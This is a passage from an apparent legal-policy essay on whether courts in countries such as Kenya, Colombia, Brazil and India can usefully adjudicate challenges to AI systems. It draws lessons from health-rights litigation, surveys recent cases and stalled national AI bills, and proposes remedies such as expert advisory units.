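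The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon thinks judges have a stronger case for intervening when a legislature has failed to act because of inertia or because it overlooked a problem than when it reasonably disagrees about what a right requires. On that view, the Indian court had good reason to refuse to write an AI code, but much weaker reason to refuse to order a list of systems. The ministry's preference for voluntary measures doesn't depend on keeping the list secret, and publishing it would have left every decision about regulation with the government and Parliament. As reported, neither of the court's orders sets a deadline for the government to answer the petitioners.

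## How far the health experience carries over to AI

Most people who sue over health care ask for something scarce, such as a drug, an operation or a place on a dialysis machine, whereas most people who sue over AI want the state to stop using a system, disclose how it works or explain a decision. Both complaints about health litigation, queue-jumping and displacement, depend on scarcity. By contrast, the order to release CoronApp's source code did not reduce anyone else's access to it, and the halt in Buenos Aires protected everyone who walked past the cameras.

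### When AI claims compete for money

Some legal claims about software are still claims on a limited budget. Suppose a cash programme has room for 100,000 families, and a model ranks applicants by predicted poverty. A family that the model wrongly ranked 130,000th sues and wins a place. Unless the budget grows, the family ranked 100,000th loses its benefit without being heard in court.

Kenya's health premiums raise a similar problem. A household that pays 825 shillings a month when it should pay 413 would save about 4,900 shillings a year if it won a correction. If a million households did the same, the Social Health Authority (SHA) would lose about 4.9 billion shillings a year. The SHA's model tends to undercharge richer households, but correcting the bills of poor households that complain would not raise what richer ones pay. To recover some of the loss from them, the SHA would have to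 change the formula for everyone.

Claimants may also ask for more AI. In 2018 Delhi's police acquired face-matching software with the backing of the Delhi High Court, which was hearing a case about missing children. The Indian Express reported in December 2019 that police had used the software to screen the crowd at a rally by the prime minister, looking for people they had filmed at protests. Patients could similarly sue for AI diagnosis. The software might cost almost nothing to copy, but the scanners and the doctors who act on the results would still be scarce.

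Halting a system can also delay benefits, as it did for young Kenyans who needed an identity card when the courts suspended Maisha Namba. Experience with health litigation is therefore a good guide to claims for money or services, but a poor guide to claims for disclosure. For claims to halt a system, its usefulness falls between the two and depends on what people lose while the system is off.

### Evidence, speed and foreign suppliers

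A judge in Porto Alegre can use a foreign clinical trial of an asthma drug because the drug acts on the body in much the same way everywhere. Evidence about software carries over less well. A system that matches passport photos accurately in one country may fail on street footage in another, and an update can suddenly change its error rate.

This makes expertise harder to reuse. In the study of Brazil's ten most litigated treatments, each treatment averaged nearly 380 court decisions, so one good review could inform hundreds of judges. An audit of a welfare model may inform only one case, but that case can affect millions of people. If an independent test of SHA's premium model cost $50,000, that would be about one cent for each of the 5 million people who pay regularly. A court that declines to order a test because of the expense is probably making a mistake.

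The slowness of litigation is a serious problem for some systems but not for others. Nevirapine did not change during the South African case, but CoronApp was gone long before the court ruled. Platforms can change their recommendation algorithms while the parties are still arguing about jurisdiction. Welfare formulas change more slowly. SHA's model rests on a 2021 survey, so evidence about its errors should stay useful for years.

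Suppliers' incentives also differ between health and AI cases. A drug company gains a sale when a judge orders that a patient receive its product, while a software company usually gains nothing from an order to disclose how its product works. Software companies therefore have less reason than drug companies to sponsor most AI lawsuits and more reason to obstruct them. That would change if patients began suing for access to particular AI diagnostic tools.

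Covilla Martínez, in *Informe nacional de Colombia*, notes that Colombian agencies obtain AI mainly from private suppliers because the state lacks the technical capacity and money to build its own. An agency may therefore lack information that a judge orders it to release. But it can refuse to buy software from a supplier that won't share test results, and a court can give it a reason to refuse by forbidding it to use software it can't explain. Foreign platforms reach their users without going through a government buyer, so users have to sue the company themselves, as in the Kenyan suits against Meta.

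### Harm without an identifiable victim

A patient who needs a drug can describe her illness to a judge. But when the risk is that a powerful model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, there is no victim until an attack happens, and no official has made a decision about any particular person. A court order restricting the model after an attack would come too late to prevent the harm.

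Public interest litigation can solve the problem of who may sue, as climate cases show. In 2015 a Pakistani farmer, Asghar Leghari, argued in the Lahore High Court that the government was violating his rights by neglecting climate change. Judge Syed Mansoor Ali Shah agreed and set up a commission of officials and experts to make sure the government carried out its own climate policy.

A claimant could use the same approach to make a government carry out an AI safety policy it had already adopted. But Leghari could rely on a published policy and a large body of climate science. Someone who says a model is too dangerous to release needs the results of tests on that model, and only the developer might have them. Even with those results, a judge in Nairobi or Bogotá could order a ministry to prepare for attacks but could not recall a model that people around the world had already downloaded.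 Courts in weak regulatory states can do least about the risk from dangerous models, and their governments will mostly depend on rules in the countries where the developers are.

### Fuller's spider's web

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller offered the best-known explanation of why some disputes don't suit courts. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in 1978 after his death, he argued that courts work by letting each affected party present evidence and reasoned arguments, and that this method fails when a problem is "polycentric", meaning it involves many interlocking interests.

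One of Fuller's examples was a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which. How much a museum wants one painting depends on which others it will receive, so a judge can't assign the paintings one by one. Fuller compared such problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere.

A health budget and Kenya's premium formula are both webs of this kind. If a judge told SHA to stop counting electricity as a sign of wealth, its analysts would have to refit the model, which would change the weights on other household facts and raise premiums for some families who had no part in the case. Whether the government completed an impact assessment before collecting data is much closer to the kind of question Fuller thought courts could answer.

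Fuller also observed that judges facing a polycentric problem sometimes turn it into one they can decide. Several Kenyan rulings fit this description. People were worried about exclusion from services or unaffordable premiums, but the judges ruled on missing documents and short consultation periods.

In *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008), the legal scholar Jeff King replied that courts decide cases with wide effects all the time, including in tax law, so interlocking interests alone can't be a reason to stay out. Fuller had conceded that nearly every case has some polycentric features. A judge can also limit the damage by choosing the right kind of court order. She could require SHA to measure its errors, publish them separately for rich and poor households, and justify any large difference, without choosing any of the weights herself. She would still have to decide how large a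 difference is too large, and Fuller's concern would apply to that decision.

### Landau on who benefits from court orders

The legal scholar David Landau argued in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012) that the choice of remedy largely determines who benefits. Courts tend to favour individual orders and orders that block a cut in benefits because both are easy to issue and popular. But these orders often help middle-class people, who are better placed to sue and often have a pension or subsidy to protect. Landau thought structural orders were more likely to reach the poor, although they demand much more of a court.

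His argument applies directly to the right to have a person review an automated decision, a remedy that many AI proposals include. Suppose a benefits model wrongly rejects 500 urban and 2,000 rural families. Half of the urban families ask for a review, but only a tenth of the rural families do, because the office is far away and the letter is hard to understand. Even if the reviewers correct every mistake they see, 250 urban and 1,800 rural families still go without the benefit. The reviews correct 450 errors, but they raise the ratio of rural to urban errors from four to about seven.

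Orders that halt a system benefit more people, but the harms they address still depend on which ones claimants bring to court and which ones judges take seriously. In the 2020 Huduma Namba case, Kenya's High Court protected everyone's DNA and home location but rejected the discrimination claim, which mattered most to people without identity documents.

Daniel Brinks and Varun Gauri challenged the wider pessimism about courts and the poor in *The Law's Majestic Equality?* (2014). They counted people who benefited indirectly from rulings as well as the claimants, and estimated that social rights litigation had strongly favoured the poor in India and South Africa but tilted slightly against them in Brazil and Indonesia. Their findings are a good reply to anyone who judges litigation only by who files the suits. But they also support Landau on remedies, because the results were better where rulings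 had collective effects. An agency that loses several similar appeals over its use of AI should therefore have to search its records for everyone with the same problem.

### Unsettling a failing agency

Charles Sabel and William Simon were more optimistic about structural cases. In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), they studied American litigation over schools, prisons, mental health institutions, police and housing. They argued that a court can intervene usefully when an agency keeps failing to meet its obligations and ordinary politics doesn't correct it. The judge doesn't need to design a better agency, because a finding against the agency stops officials from carrying on as before and forces them to negotiate with the people they have failed. Ideally, the two sides agree on measurable goals, publish the results and revise the plan as they learn.

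Colombia's health judgment, T-760, worked partly in this way. The Buenos Aires case comes closest among the AI cases, because the city could not restart its cameras until the oversight bodies were working and someone had tested the software. Kenya's 2026 health insurance ruling required a plan and quarterly reports but let the scheme continue, so officials could delay without losing anything they needed.

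The theory's main weakness is its assumption that an agency could do better if somebody pushed it. An American school district usually has professional staff and records, but a weak agency may have neither and may respond only with paperwork. A higher court can also remove the pressure, as Kenya's Court of Appeal did when it stayed the ruling against the health insurance laws.

A court's bargaining power also depends on whether the agency can return to its old system. Police in Buenos Aires could go back to looking for fugitives without face-matching, but Kenya's government had already replaced its old health fund, so switching off the new scheme would have hurt patients first. The court's power is greatest before the old system disappears, which is a reason to decide early whether to suspend a new one.

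### People outside the courtroom

Indian judges have relaxed ordinary procedure more than most. In *Courting the People* (2017), the legal scholar Anuj Bhuwania blamed this relaxed procedure, rather than a few bad judges, for the failures of public interest litigation. He argued that it lets judges expand a case far beyond the original complaint, rely on investigators they choose themselves, and issue orders against people who never had a hearing. In Delhi, judges responded to petitions about matters such as pollution by ordering factories closed and slums cleared, often without hearing the workers and residents.

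The Delhi missing-children case shows how this could happen with AI. Nobody who might later join a protest was in court to object to the police buying face-matching software. The petition about children and social media that the Supreme Court took up in November 2026 could have a similar problem, since effective age checks might require adults to prove their age too.

If courts abandoned public interest litigation, people secretly scored by an AI system would have no practical way to challenge it. Courts can instead improve how they hear these cases. In 2008 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that Johannesburg had to engage meaningfully with the occupiers of unsafe buildings before evicting them. A court hearing an AI petition could similarly require notice to the groups an order would affect and appoint a lawyer for those who can't organise. It should be especially careful with orders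 that create new surveillance, which usually burden people who aren't before the court more than orders to stop or disclose something.

### Does a claimant need a statute?

Fuller's theory suggests that AI claimants should do best when they can point to a clear rule. One easily tested version predicts that claims succeed when they rest on a statute already in force, such as a data protection or information law, and fail when claimants ask a court to make rules where none exist.

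| Case | Main legal basis | Result | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoronApp code, Colombia, 2025 | Transparency statute | Won | Yes |
| Huduma Namba cards, Kenya, 2021 | Data protection statute | Won | Yes |
| Worldcoin iris scans, Kenya, 2025 | Data protection statute and constitution | Won | Yes |
| Meta's advertising profiles, Nigeria, 2026 | Constitutional privacy and data protection statute | Won | Yes |
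| Rules for government AI, India, 2026 | Constitutional rights | Refused | Yes |
| "Mental sovereignty", India, 2026 | A proposed new right | Refused | Yes |
| Huduma Namba DNA and location data, Kenya, 2020 | Mainly constitutional privacy | Won | No |
| SyRI fraud detection, Netherlands, 2020 | Right to privacy | Won | No |
| Platform liability, Brazil, 2025 | Constitution, against an existing statute | Court wrote new rules | No |
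| Maisha Namba, Kenya, 2023 | Data protection statute | Halted, then halt lifted | No |

*Selected cases. "Won" refers to the main ruling and does not mean that the order changed the system.*

The hypothesis fits six of these ten cases, but the exceptions are more informative than the count. Six in ten is not a success rate, because the cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, and both refusals came from the same court within four months.

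Kenyan and Dutch claimants won on privacy without needing a supporting statute because they asked judges to strike down something specific. The Brazilian court did write general rules, but it did so while settling two real disputes. In Pakistan, Leghari relied on both constitutional rights and a policy the government had published but not carried out. The Indian judges in *Vishaka* could draw on a treaty.

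A better version of the hypothesis is that claimants do well when judges can compare what the state did with an existing standard, and badly when they would have to invent both the standard and the system for enforcing it. A statute is the easiest standard to use, but a constitutional right, a treaty or an official promise can sometimes serve instead. Even a clear statute can't guarantee a lasting win, as the Maisha Namba case shows.

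A country without an AI law may still have laws on data, public records and administrative procedure, so courts are often less inventive than they appear. Covilla Martínez concludes that Colombia's general rules were enough to secure algorithmic transparency in at least one case, CoronApp.

They have not prevented other problems. Covilla Martínez cites classification errors and decisions that people could not appeal, and uses two systems to show how weak current controls are. Sisbén classifies households, and the family welfare institute has used BETTO to choose contractors.

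A Colombian decree allows agencies to automate the internal steps that lead to a decision, but in Covilla Martínez's reading it does not authorise a machine to make the decision itself. If that is right, someone who could prove that no official had decided her case might win under existing law. This would be hard to prove because the agency holds the records.

Relying on existing statutes steers lawyers towards the harms those statutes describe and away from others. For example, a data protection law gives a judge no standard for deciding whether a health insurer is charging the poor too much.

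### Three AI bills, none of them law

Brazil, Colombia and Kenya have all tried to pass general AI laws. By early December 2026, none had succeeded.

Brazil's bill has gone furthest. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). It would sort AI systems by risk, based on their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and set rules for each level. The Senate then sent it to the Chamber of Deputies and shelved several older bills, two of them from 2019 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, official record).

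A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), but the bill then stalled. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported in June 2026 that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, would hold a vote only once the Chamber and the Senate had agreed on the text, which the deputy in charge was still drafting. In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was apparently still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders.

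TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that a narrower Brazilian bill, on consumers' rights, had cleared the Chamber's science and technology committee in June. The bill includes audits for discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions, which would give claimants the kind of standard they now lack.

Colombia has had to start again on AI legislation. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* reports that the government's bill, which combined more than 13 proposals, lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote. Congress must drop any bill it doesn't finish within two annual sessions. The bill lapsed even though President Petro had asked for urgent treatment the previous September. A different general AI bill had lapsed about a year earlier.

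The bill would have banned real-time facial recognition in public places unless a judge authorised it in an urgent case, such as a search for a missing person. A new authority would have strictly supervised systems that allocate state subsidies or assess the risk of reoffending. *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* (Lozano, 2026) reports that the technology industry asked Congress to drop the bill, arguing that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of those use AI. This argument is odd, because companies that don't use AI would have little to comply with.

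Members of Congress quickly introduced new bills. Lozano counts two and Revista Raya at least three. One largely repeats the text of the old bill, but Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects the new government not to support it as it stands.

Kenya's AI bill, proposed by one senator, Karen Nyamu, would have created an AI commissioner to register and audit systems, investigate complaints and enforce the law. In October 2026 the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the committee thought the bill would drive out local developers through fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, possible prison terms and strict compliance duties. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour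 of National Policy*, reported that the committee had recommended the Senate not proceed until the country has a national AI policy.

The systems in Kenya's main court cases belong to the government, Meta and Worldcoin. The worry about start-ups is reasonable, but a law limited to public bodies and very large companies would have avoided most of that problem.

### Do judgments prompt laws or replace them?

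Judgments sometimes lead to legislation. In Pakistan, a 2017 statute created a climate council that took over from the commission in Leghari's case. Kenya's Parliament passed its data protection law while the first Huduma Namba case was pending, although the case may not have been the main reason. Brazil's Congress legislated within months of a ruling that let health insurers refuse treatments outside the official list. Millions of insured people noticed that the ruling had reduced their coverage, whereas few voters notice when a court orders an agency to publish source code.

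Little evidence suggests that court rulings produced the three AI bills. Colombia's government filed its bill in July 2025, five months after the CoronApp judgment, but legislators had been proposing AI laws before then. Brazil's Senate passed its bill before the country's top court ruled on platforms.

There is also little evidence that judgments are replacing legislation. The reported reasons for delay are elections, disagreement between chambers, lack of time and industry opposition. Legislators are not reported to have held back because judges had already dealt with the problem, though they might not admit it if they had. Still, the court-ordered rules are too narrow to fully replace legislation. Colombia's transparency directive, for example, doesn't cover an ordinary employer that uses software to reject job applicants.

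Brazil's elections are a partial exception. Startupi reports that while Congress postponed its AI bill, companies had to comply immediately with strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court. But Brazilian law lets that court issue general rules for elections, a regulatory role that ordinary courts don't have.

### Which health repairs could work for AI

NatJus, Brazil's system of expert units that advise judges, is probably the most promising reform from health litigation to copy for AI. A similar unit for AI could tell a judge whether an impact assessment covers the main risks, whether releasing code would endanger users' data, or how often a model misclassifies poor households. University engineers and civil-society groups did some of this work in the CoronApp case, but a court can't rely on volunteers every time.

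An AI unit would need stronger powers than NatJus has. NatJus can answer many questions from medical records and published studies, but an AI unit would often need a model's weights, its past decisions and independent information on the people it assessed. The judge would have to order the agency to provide these, with confidentiality rules for sensitive data. Because few experts are available and many work for suppliers, smaller countries might do better to share a unit or use a regional list of universities.

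Advice also has to carry weight with judges, which the Brazilian medicines commission's advice long did not. A court that creates an AI unit should require judges to consult it in cases that depend on technical facts, and to give reasons if they reject its advice.

Other repairs would do harm if courts applied them to AI unchanged. Brazil now requires patients who want an unlisted drug to prove that good scientific evidence supports it. This works, if imperfectly, because researchers publish drug trials. An equivalent rule for AI would require claimants to prove a system's error rate when only the agency has the data. The burden of proof should fall on the agency, as it did under Colombia's transparency statute, so that the agency doesn't benefit from not knowing how well its system works.

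The natural AI counterpart to Colombia's list of excluded treatments is a list of forbidden uses, like the one in the failed Colombian bill. A legislature is better placed than a court to write such a list because it can hear from everyone with a stake and change the list later. Judges can still build one slowly by ruling on individual uses.

Health agencies could also learn from lawsuits where their supply chains were failing, and an agency that uses AI could learn from complaints in the same way. If SHA recorded every corrected premium by county and household type, it might find that its model regularly overcharges farmers after a bad harvest. This would cost little and need no new law, although the records would miss families who never complain.

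Of the remedies developed in health cases, AI orders most clearly lack an automatic consequence for missing a deadline. In T-760, the court ruled that if the government failed to merge the children's health plans in time, every child would get the better plan. A Kenyan judge could give SHA six months to publish an independent test of its premium model, and rule that if SHA missed the deadline, informal households could pay the legal minimum of 300 shillings a month until the test was published. This default would be expensive because it would also cut premiums for prosperous traders, so the judge would need to limit it to households below some simple threshold. But it would let patients keep their cover and give SHA a strong reason to publish the test on time.
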